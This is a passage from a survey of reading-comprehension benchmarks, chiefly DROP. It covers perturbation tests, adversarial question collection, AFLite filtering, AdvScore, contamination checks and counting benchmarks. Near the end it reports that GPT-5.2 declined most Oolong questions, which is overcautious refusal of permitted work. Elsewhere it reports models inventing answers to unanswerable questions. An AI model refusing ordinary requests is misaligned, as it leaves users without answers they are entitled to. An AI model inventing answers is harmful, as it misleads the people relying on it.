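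Sixteen hours is little work compared with building DROP, but later researchers have also tried to automate the edits. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) generated them by program for several datasets, including DROP, and had crowd workers judge which were valid. Other automatic edits should leave the answer unchanged. In *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022), Xu, Zhou and colleagues wrote out numbers as words, so that "192" became "one hundred and ninety-two", and BART's accuracy on DROP's numerical questions fell by 13.8 points, though the change would not trouble a human reader. The failure may have more to do with recognising numbers than with understanding the rest of the passage, but understanding the passage requires both.

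### Edits made by Wikipedia's own editors

Researchers' edits may not resemble the changes that texts undergo in ordinary use, so Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, took their edits from Wikipedia's revision histories. For passages from nine reading benchmarks, they found later versions of the same paragraphs and kept those that still contained the reference answers. They left the questions and reference answers unchanged and tested 42 models, from BERT and its relatives to language models such as GPT-4o.

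The edits made almost no difference on SQuAD. No BERT-family model lost more than about 3% of its score, and most of the language models lost less than 1.5%. On DROP, the 13 open language models tested lost between 7.8% and 43.2%. Their average of 22.2% was the largest average loss on any benchmark. On HotpotQA, the average loss was 4.7%. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 40 counts as 20%.

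Wu and colleagues conclude that natural edits seriously impair discrete reasoning. Outdated reference answers may also explain part of the fall in DROP scores. Checking that the reference answer still appears in the passage works well for SQuAD, where the answer is a span, but much less well for a calculated number. If an editor corrected the ferry company's purchase from three boats to two, the right answer for 1905 would change from four to three. The old answer would still pass the check if "four" appeared elsewhere in the paragraph, and a model that read the new version correctly would lose credit. The researchers had people check edited passages only for SQuAD, so it is unknown how much of the fall on DROP comes from outdated answers.

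The GPT-4o test used only two small sets of SQuAD questions, chosen because BERT-family models had answered them correctly with one version of the passage and wrongly with the other. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. Not all of these deliberately difficult cases are fair, since people could find the answer in only 86% of a sample of 210 edited passages that had misled the older models.

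Some of the fair ones resemble the misleading sentences that Jia and Liang wrote on purpose. One paragraph lists business leaders who attended the University of Chicago, and the question is which of them was chief executive of Goldman Sachs (Jon Corzine). A later version adds more names, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who went on to run another firm. Given that version, GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model switched their answers from Corzine to the former chief operating officer.

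In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), the same group looked for a possible cause. They chose eight open language models whose training data is public and measured how closely each edited passage resembled the Wikipedia text the model had trained on. The models' accuracy generally fell as the resemblance decreased, while people's accuracy did not consistently fall. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.1% on the passages that most resembled its training text and 12.5% on those that least resembled it.

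The 12.5% score on yes-or-no questions is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers had removed every question the model could answer correctly without the passage. On the remaining questions, its answer from memory was wrong, so a model that ignored the passage would score close to zero. The low score therefore suggests that the model mostly repeated its earlier answer when the passage was unfamiliar, though the group of least familiar passages may also have been small. The fall was much gentler on HotpotQA, and the study did not include DROP.

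### Which checks cover newer models

Researchers have repeated the missing-text tests on recent models more than any other test, though mostly with different benchmarks. In 2026, Jenkins and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue without the paragraphs. *OKBench* (2025) tests open and proprietary models both with and without the article, using questions about recent news, which models are less likely to remember. People guessed only 10% of its answers correctly before reading the article.

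Language models can decline to answer, which the DROP models of 2021 could not do. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models questions that they should decline, including unanswerable ones from SQuAD2.0 and MuSiQue, but the models often answered anyway. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it. This failure differs from NAQANet's, because a model that invents an answer has failed to detect that evidence is missing, but it has not used a shortcut to reach a correct answer.

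*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for both failures. The test used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which give sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and ask the solver to translate others. The researchers deleted one example from each puzzle, either a random one or the only one containing a word that a question needed, such as the Pali word for "is". They told the models to write "N/A" when the remaining examples were not enough.

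Of the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on none that it had answered before the deletion, Gemini on two and Claude on 21. Claude abstained about as often after a random deletion as after the deletion of a necessary example. Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after the researchers deleted an example that Gemini had identified as essential. Gemini may have memorized the published puzzle or worked out the missing word from related ones. Some of the rise could also be chance, because each model attempted each version only once.

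The newest of these results for DROP come from the Wikipedia edits, tested on open models with at most 14 billion parameters. No published study seems to have repeated the tests with shuffled questions, replaced passages or experts' contrast sets on a leading model of 2026. Results from replaced passages would also be harder to interpret now, because a model may answer from memory. Contrast sets that edit the passage would avoid this problem, as an invented former name would in the bonobo question.

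## Using adversarial questions to train and compare models

Designers can use the questions that a model gets wrong to train new models or to compare existing ones. Both uses depend on how well those questions represent the whole task. Training on them may teach a model what it has yet to learn, but they may leave out most of what people ordinarily ask. When they are used to compare models, they may be harder for the model that the writers had to fool than for other models that read no better.

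### A randomised trial of training data

In "Beat the AI", models trained on questions written against stronger adversaries scored lower on SQuAD. But SQuAD's own questions came from different writers several years earlier, so the two kinds of training data differed in more than the adversary. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) isolated the adversary's effect by randomly assigning writers to work with or without one.

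The 741 writers worked on 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a 2020 model that learns by spotting replaced words), and a third wrote without a model. All three groups saw the same passages and earned $0.75 for five questions whose answers were spans of the passage. Writers who faced a model earned another $0.15 for each question on which the model's F1 was below 40%, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced about 50,000 questions per group.

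Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of equal size for each adversary. If three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the first set included those three, and the second included any three of the five, whether or not they fooled BERT. The third included three of the five questions that a writer without a model had asked about the same passage. For BERT, each set had about 11,300 questions.

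The table gives exact-match scores, averaged over ten training runs, for BERT and RoBERTa trained on these sets. The "Adversarial" column covers the part of "Beat the AI" whose writers tried to write questions RoBERTa would get wrong, and the DROP column covers only questions with span answers.

| Model and training questions | Adversarial | SQuAD | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, successful attempts | 11.0 | 42.6 | 27.2 | 11.5 |
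| BERT, any attempts | 12.4 | 51.9 | 37.5 | 14.4 |
| BERT, ordinary questions | 9.1 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa, successful attempts | 21.9 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, any attempts | 21.3 | 65.4 | 50.7 | 38.1 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary questions | 12.8 | 66.4 | 52.0 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions helped models on adversarial tests, especially RoBERTa. But on nine of twelve other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten points on six of them. BERT's results varied a lot between training runs, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. RoBERTa's results varied much less, and it also did better on SQuAD and HotpotQA after training on ordinary questions, though by smaller margins.

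DROP, whose question writers worked against BiDAF, is again the exception. Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's score on DROP by 10 to 14 points, probably in part because people writing against a model ask more questions that need numerical reasoning. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written against BERT, whether or not they fooled it, needed such reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones.

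### Why failed attempts helped

RoBERTa scored 5.4 points higher on SQuAD after training on a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT than after training only on those that succeeded. On average, 3.3 of the five questions written for each passage fooled BERT, so about two-thirds of the random sample would have been successful questions too. Replacing the other third with questions that BERT had answered correctly was enough to produce the gain.

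Part of the reason is probably that the successful attempts included fewer questions of the kinds BERT already answered well. Among about 1,130 development questions of each type, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the attempts collected whether or not they succeeded and 50 of the successful ones. Across the same three sets, questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while those beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 492 to 587. BERT seems to have been good at finding dates and people, so writers earned fewer bonuses by asking about them. A new model trained only on the successful attempts gets less practice with such questions, even though it needs to answer them too.

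Faulty questions may also have contributed to the difference, since they are more common among a model's failures than among its correct answers. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were wrong, so many individual errors could have remained. The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from errors and how much from the narrower range of questions.

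Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones did less harm than training on the new questions alone, but it still lowered some scores. RoBERTa scored 61.9 on SQuAD when trained on only the existing questions. Adding 11,000 successful attempts lowered the score to 58.2, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 66.6.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Adversarial NLI had three rounds and retrained the adversary for each new one. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty such rounds, also on natural language inference. To make that many rounds feasible, they used only ten paragraphs, all from old books.

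One group of crowd workers wrote statements without a model, one faced the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one faced a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round, or 11,000 in total. After other workers checked the labels, each group had about 7,000 to 7,700 statements left.

In the final round, the retrained model led writers to produce statements that required more reasoning. For a paragraph about the scientist Michael Faraday, a worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the retrained model wrote that he had "at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires the reader to work out how the people in the paragraph are related and count them.

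For the test, eight specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without using a model, and the researchers removed 21 on which too few crowd workers chose the right label. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy over the first four rounds, but its benefits soon levelled off. After twenty rounds, the model trained on data from the group with the retrained adversary reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

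The adversarial statements were more varied. In samples of equal size, they contained 25,600 different pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary ones. They were also harder to label without the paragraphs. A model given only the statements labelled 75.4% of the ordinary ones correctly, but only 69.7% of those written against the retrained model. An adversarial statement cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues considered it better value because training on fewer of them improved the model more.

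This result is compatible with the randomised trial because the two studies tested different things. Wallace and colleagues tested models on new statements about the ten paragraphs they had trained on, with about 700 training statements per paragraph. On two inference tests with other texts, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the RoBERTa model they had started from. Kaushik and colleagues tested mostly on other texts, and their adversarial data came from a single round.

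Many rounds of adversarial writing can therefore cover a small set of passages thoroughly without making a model better at reading unfamiliar texts. Twenty rounds over thousands of passages might do more, but neither study had the resources to test this. The two studies also used different tasks, one with questions answered by a span of text and the other with statements to label.

### Choosing a test by one model's mistakes

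When designers use adversarial questions to compare models, the ranking can depend on which model they used to select the questions. Suppose models A and B each miss 200 of 1,000 sound questions, and 100 of those questions are missed by both. Both models are 80% accurate. If the designer keeps only the 200 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the designer keeps only B's misses, the scores are reversed.

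A third model, C, misses only 150 questions, but A missed all of those too.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Misses shared with A | Score on A's 200 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 100 | 50% |
| C | 85% | 150 | 25% |

C is the most accurate of the three models but ranks below B on the filtered test. The test includes only questions that A answered incorrectly, so it leaves out the 100 questions that B got wrong and A got right.

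If the designer knows that A was the adversary, the easiest precaution is to leave A out of the ranking. This doesn't help with C, which could be a newer version of A with many of the same weaknesses.

### AFLite, step by step

Designers can also use adversarial filtering to choose questions after people have written them. This lets them try many adversaries on the same questions, which would cost far too much with human writers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a filter called AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", and used it on sentences in which the reader has to decide which of two people or things a blank refers to.

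1. **Prepare a model.** They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 questions, then discarded those 6,000.
2. **Turn the questions into numbers.** RoBERTa converted each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. **Train simple classifiers.** They picked 10,000 questions at random and trained a linear classifier, which just adds up weighted numbers, to predict the right option from these lists. The classifier then predicted the answers to all the other questions. They did this 64 times with different random selections.
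4. **Score each question.** A question's score is the share of correct predictions from the classifiers that had not trained on it. If 48 classifiers predicted its answer and 40 were right, it scores 0.83.
5. **Remove the most predictable questions.** They removed the 500 with the highest scores, leaving out any that scored below 0.75.
6. **Repeat.** They trained new classifiers on what was left and stopped when a round removed fewer than 500 questions, or when fewer than 10,000 remained.

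This left 12,282 questions. One of the removed sentences is about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them exciting. A classifier can match the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. Matching positive and negative words doesn't help with a sentence that was kept, which says that Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school.

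AFLite needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits multiple choice and inference better than questions answered with a span or a number. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) therefore applied it to a version of SQuAD in which the model only judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. RoBERTa's accuracy on this version fell from 93.7% to 77.7% after filtering.

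When Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to filter the inference benchmark SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, although it still scored 88.3% after training on a random selection of the same size. Human accuracy fell less, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so RoBERTa went from 4.5 points ahead of people to about 15 points behind them. The filter therefore removed many questions that RoBERTa found easier than people did, but it also made the test harder for people. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove questions that are simply easy along with those that contain shortcuts.

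The best evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts comes from training models on the examples it keeps. Using a milder filter, Le Bras and colleagues kept 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 training examples, trained a model on them, and tested it on HANS, a set of misleading inference examples. In some of these, every word of the statement also occurs in the passage, but the statement doesn't follow from it. On one kind of HANS example, the model's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% for a model trained on all the data. On a broader set of diagnostic tests, the changes were small and went in both directions.

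### Eighteen adversaries and their rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used AFLite to test how much the choice of adversary affects comparisons between models. They filtered the validation questions of four datasets with each of 18 models separately, then scored all 18 on each filtered set. Two of the datasets test inference. The other two are multiple-choice sets about everyday situations, including Cosmos QA, which asks about short personal narratives. They changed AFLite to train its classifiers only on training questions, so that the validation questions did not influence their own removal.

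Filtering with a stronger adversary left questions that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing. On three datasets, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary became stronger, possibly because a strong adversary correctly answers, and so removes, some questions that mislead weak models.

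The ranking of the models changed from one adversary to another, most of all on the two inference datasets. On the multiple-choice sets, the better models still tended to rank higher. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If 18 models are spread evenly between 35% and 45%, neighbours in the ranking are only about 0.6 points apart. With 1,000 questions left in a filtered set, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so many models would change places even if the choice of adversary did not favour any model.

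Almost all the models that shared their original training with the adversary fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose. Chance doesn't explain this pattern. Phang and colleagues scored a separately trained copy of the adversary, so the penalty comes from weaknesses that the copies share. They found signs of the same penalty in questions that people had written against a model. On the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, most other models did about as well as random guessing, while RoBERTa, the adversary, did worse.

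In the inference datasets, which record five people's labels for each example, people also agreed less on the examples that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If they are ambiguous, scoring models against the majority label is unfair, and they suggest asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

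### Panels of models

Using several adversaries spreads the penalty over more models but doesn't remove it. According to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026), some recent benchmarks drop every candidate question that a set number of models on a panel answer correctly. Suppose a panel has five models and the benchmark drops questions that at least three get right. If exactly two of the other four models answer a question correctly, the fifth model's answer decides whether the question stays. A correct answer removes the question, so the fifth model gets no credit for it, while a wrong answer keeps the question in the benchmark and counts against that model. A model outside the panel can answer the question without affecting whether it stays.

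A panel member's vote can therefore only lower its own score relative to that of an equally good outsider. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* uses a mathematical identity to establish the direction of this penalty and measures how the penalty's size changes with the number of panel members.

A filter can also miss shortcuts that another model can use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the same items with the question hidden. A low partial-input score for the model used in filtering is therefore weak evidence that a later model needs to read the question.

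### Does adversarial selection hide the ability being measured?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree with the designers of adversarial benchmarks that older benchmarks no longer worked, because models outscored people on them while failing simple cases. But they argue that the designers' remedy, collecting questions that current models fail, is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark".

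Their argument starts from construct validity. If one system clearly beats another on a test of reading Wikipedia paragraphs, this should be strong evidence that it reads such paragraphs better. For this to hold, the test must cover all the skills that reading them takes, including those current models already have. Adversarial selection removes a skill from the test once the adversary has mastered it. If the adversary answers every question about dates correctly, no question about dates remains, and a new model that often gets dates wrong doesn't score any lower for it.

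Bowman and Dahl also object that a model can reach the top of the ranking on such a test merely by making different mistakes from the adversary, as B does in the illustration, even if it doesn't make fewer. A developer could aim for this by training a model on none of the texts the adversary learned from. Bowman and Dahl point out that any imperfect model would look hopeless on a test made entirely of its own errors.

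They would rather keep ordinary test sets and improve them with better instructions, more checking, and experts who fill gaps in what crowd workers wrote. But this is expensive, because most ordinary questions are now too easy to separate good models. A few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes far more. They estimate, optimistically, that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. With an adversarial test, less of the budget goes to questions that every model answers correctly, which is the best practical reason to use one.

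Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, answered several of these objections in the same year. They consider a model's average performance less interesting than its worst, because a system in a critical setting has to handle unusual cases. A test of worst cases doesn't need to represent everything people ask. This argument reasonably justifies reporting the score as a measure of how a model handles hard cases, but not using it to rank models by general reading ability.

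They advise continuing to test models on earlier rounds and fixed benchmarks, which would also cover skills the models have already mastered. They would add questions that people had asked for their own reasons. These measures largely answer the objection about coverage.

To address the bias against a single adversary, Kiela and colleagues recommend using a group of models with different designs, each trained several times. They admit that the group cannot include future models, and that it can stand in for them only if its members are already fairly good at the task. Phang's results and the later work on panels suggest that this is the weakest of the replies. A larger group makes it less likely that one model's quirks decide which questions stay, but every model in the group is still at a disadvantage against new models.

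The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bowman and Dahl would accept supplementing an ordinary benchmark with occasional competitions that measure how hard it is for people to fool each of several systems. Each system would have its own writers trying to fool it, so none would gain just because its mistakes differ from another's.

### AdvScore: asking people as well as models

A question that a model fails is useful as a test of reading only if a capable person can answer it. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, built this condition into a score, AdvScore, which is positive only when able people do better than able models. It extends the formula from educational testing that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions:

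P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − z))

As before, θ is the ability of the person or model and z is the difficulty of the question. The new term, γ, measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. "What is the capital of Georgia?" should have a γ near zero, because Atlanta and Tbilisi are both defensible and even an expert may give the answer the writer did not intend. "Who founded Tbilisi?" might have the same success rate but a much higher γ, because people who know more are more likely to get it right.

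Sung and colleagues estimate these numbers from the answers of many people and models, then combine three quantities for each question:

- **The margin, μ**, is the probability that an able person answers correctly minus the probability that an able model does. "Able" means having the average ability of those who are above average in their own group.
- **The disagreement, δ**, is how much the probability of a correct answer varies among the most expert people.
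- **The discriminability, κ**, is how much the question reveals about ability. The researchers calculate it from an integral, which for a positive γ simplifies to κ = 1 − e^−γ.

The score is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

For a question with z = 0 and γ = 1, able people with an ability of 2 have a 0.88 chance of answering correctly, and able models with an ability of 0 have a 0.50 chance, so the margin is 0.38. If δ is 0.05 and κ is 0.63, the question's AdvScore is (0.38 / 1.05) × 1.63, or 0.59. If the models had the higher ability, the margin and the score would be negative. A dataset's AdvScore is the average of its questions' scores.

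Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using the answers of ten models. TrickMe contains quiz questions, FM2 contains claims to check, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. They built the fourth, AdvQA, themselves. Writers in a competition submitted 399 questions while watching how several models answered. Editors and teams of quiz experts then helped remove ambiguous questions, which left 182.

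| Dataset | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Bamboogle distinguishes between more and less able answerers as well as AdvQA does, but models did better on it than people. For example, when asked who directed the highest-grossing film, GPT-4 answered James Cameron and a person answered "No idea". An AdvQA question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for. A person answered Putin, but GPT-4 named the country instead of its president.

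The disagreement term does less to exclude ambiguous questions than intended. δ measures the spread of probabilities between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 0.5 and never reduces a score by more than a third. Bamboogle's δ of 0.11 reduces its score by only about a tenth. The formula also calculates δ from the experts' estimated abilities rather than their answers to the question, so conflicting answers from two experts of equal estimated ability would not increase δ.

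The ranking of the datasets may also depend on who answered the questions. AdvQA's human answers came from eight teams of quiz experts and 165 crowd workers, while Bamboogle's came only from crowd workers. An expert team would be unlikely to answer "No idea" to a question about a famous film. Both datasets required knowledge of facts about the world. A version of AdvScore for reading comprehension would give everyone the same passage, which should make the human scores depend less on what people already know.

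AdvScore can also track how a set of questions ages. Sung and colleagues calculated it with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe started with the highest score and fell sharply, while FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onward. AdvQA fell least, but it was also the newest of the four, with questions from a competition in spring 2023. Its score of 0.31 was calculated with models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Researchers could update the score by collecting answers from newer models and reusing the 1,839 human answers.

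## What the scores of current models show

In 2019, the best model that Dua and colleagues tested on DROP scored 47.0 F1, against 96.4 for people. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported 92.2 for its model R1. Better reading accounts for only part of this rise, because developers also changed how they test models.

### DROP from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

The early models were trained on DROP's 77,409 training questions before they were tested. Developers of large language models usually skip this step and instead put a few solved questions in the prompt before the one they want answered. A 3-shot score is the result from a prompt with three solved questions.

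*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored 36.5 F1 on DROP with a few examples in the prompt. That was slightly above BERT's 32.7 but far below the best specialised system's 89.1. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with specialised systems on seven academic benchmarks. DROP was the only one on which GPT-4 scored lower, with 80.9 against 88.4. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with five other models.

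| Model | Year of report | Examples in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None | 23.6 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | One | 34.3 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | A few | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Three | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Three | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | Three | 83.7 |
| o1-mini | 2025 | Three | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | Three | 88.3 |
| o1 | 2025 | OpenAI's own figure | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 | Three | 91.6 |
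| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Three | 92.2 |

GPT-3 gained 13 points on DROP from the examples in its prompt alone. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, since DROP's scoring penalises extra words.

OpenAI tested the base version of GPT-4, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant, and mentioned written reasoning only for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek allowed it up to 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek took its prompts from simple-evals, a public collection of test programs. It used OpenAI's score for o1 because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The 11-point gap between GPT-4 and R1 therefore reflects a better model, more room for reasoning and possibly a different prompt. The best scores listed for specialised systems are also inconsistent, since a record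 on an unchanged test can't fall, but the 2020 report gives 89.1 and the 2023 report gives 88.4.

### Where DROP still separates models

DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3 and gave it extra training in reasoning. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 only 39.2%, but on DROP they were 0.6 points apart. DROP was probably too easy to show an improvement in R1's reading, as happens with saturated benchmarks. R1 did much better than V3 on FRAMES, another test of reasoning over documents, with 82.5% against 73.3%. Better reading could not raise DROP scores to 100% anyway, since Vendrow and colleagues traced about three quarters of models' apparent errors on a DROP sample to the benchmark itself.

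A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still separate weaker ones. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares open base models on a 16-gigabyte graphics processor. Their DROP scores range from about 30 to 72. No model scored above 3.33% on AIME 2026, or one problem in thirty, so the harder test barely separated them.

Two other reports from 2026 use DROP's 3-shot F1 as one of two reading tests. *MobileMoE* covers models designed to run on devices such as phones, and *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* covers networks that pass text through the same layers several times. *MobileMoE* reports scores with written reasoning switched off, so its DROP scores and R1's 92.2 come from different procedures, although both are labelled "3-shot F1".

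### Known passages and known answers

A model may also do well on a benchmark because the material was in its training data. This contamination is an especially high risk for DROP because its passages come from Wikipedia, which most language models train on.

A model that has trained on the ferry passage may remember who sold the business in 1912, but it still has to work out how many boats the company owned at the end of 1905. If its training data also contained that question with the answer "four", it could answer without reading the passage or doing the calculation.

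OpenAI tried to remove benchmark texts from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* therefore flags benchmark examples that share a run of 13 words with the training data, including more than 90% of the examples in DROP. In every match the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the source text but not the question and answer.

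*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes a similar check on a training set almost five times as large. Only 61 of 9,536 DROP questions had no overlap with it. The model scored 33.0 F1 on those 61 and 22.4 on the full set, whereas memorisation should have made the full-set score higher. But 61 questions are too few to show whether memorisation raised the score, and they may have been easier for reasons unrelated to overlap.

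For GPT-4, OpenAI counted about 21% of a sample of DROP questions as contaminated. The model scored 82.8 on the clean questions and 82.5 on the whole sample, which implies about 81 on the contaminated ones. The much lower contamination figure is probably due to a different way of matching text rather than cleaner training data.

These checks suggest that contamination did little to raise the DROP scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4. They are less reassuring about later models, because DROP's development questions and answers have been public since 2019 and copies have had years to spread. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek removed training text that shared a ten-word sequence with an evaluation question or its solution, but it acknowledges that this filter can miss paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated. The filter can also miss short questions. For example, "Which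 kicker kicked the most field goals?" has only seven words, so the filter can catch a copy only if some of the surrounding text matches too.

### Counting with and without written reasoning

The kicker question requires a reader to count four field goals in a short report. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, tested how well models count more items in longer texts. They scattered 1 to 20 records, such as a city and its score, through 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of other writing and asked how many there were. They compared answers with and without written reasoning in twelve groups of models.

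Without written reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest texts was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Averaged over all record counts and text lengths, written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

To find out why, Shan and colleagues examined the internal states of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. A model that answers immediately spreads its attention over all the records and has to estimate their number in one step, much as NAQANet chose a count from ten labels. Its internal states for neighbouring counts overlap, and a simple classifier using Qwen's states could identify how many records the model had passed only 46% of the time. When Qwen reasoned in writing, it listed the records one by one, looking up each one before writing it down. The classifier could then identify its place in the list 98% of the time.

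The researchers also tested whether Qwen uses this record of its place. They copied its internal state from one entry in the list to the entry before it. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen then skipped a record and continued from the later place, which it never did in 30 control trials. Once the list was complete, Qwen hardly needed the passage. Erasing its internal representations of the records in the passage left accuracy at 97%, but erasing those of the list reduced accuracy to 1%.

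Even with a list, long counts are error-prone because every lookup has to succeed, as does every step in a MuSiQue chain. If each lookup fails independently 2% of the time, a model counts five records correctly 90% of the time and twenty records 67%.

### Oolong: classify, then count

Those records are easy to recognise. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the model must also classify each item before counting.

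Half of Oolong consists of short texts from existing classification datasets, such as phone messages that may be spam. Each text has a date and a user number but no label. A model receives a long list of these texts and must answer questions such as which label is most common or whether one label became more frequent after a certain date. The researchers kept the individual decisions easy by removing any text that two fairly weak models both misclassified.

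When the answer is a number, the score is

0.75^|y − ŷ|

where y is the correct number and ŷ is the model's answer. If the correct count is 40, an answer of 42 earns 0.56, while DROP would give it nothing. But the penalty depends on the absolute error, so an answer of 990 earns only 0.06 when the correct count is 1,000. Part of any fall in longer texts may therefore come from the scoring rule.

The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays *Dungeons & Dragons*. The reference answers come from fans' handmade records of every dice roll and spell. One episode is about 55,000 tokens long, roughly 200 times the length of a DROP passage.

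| Model | Short texts, 8,000 tokens | Short texts, 128,000 tokens | One episode | Three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

R1, which had scored 92.2 on DROP, did worse than random guessing on the short texts. The main reason seems to be that it often didn't finish its responses. In a sample of 2,400, 56% contained no answer and 76% broke off mid-sentence, apparently because R1 tried to label every item and ran out of tokens. It did much better on a single episode, where it didn't have to classify every line.

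GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5 because it often refused to answer. With 256,000 tokens of short texts, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 therefore answered about 17% of all questions correctly, and GPT-5 about 37%. GPT-5.2 may have attempted easier questions, so its higher accuracy on the ones it attempted doesn't prove that it counts better.

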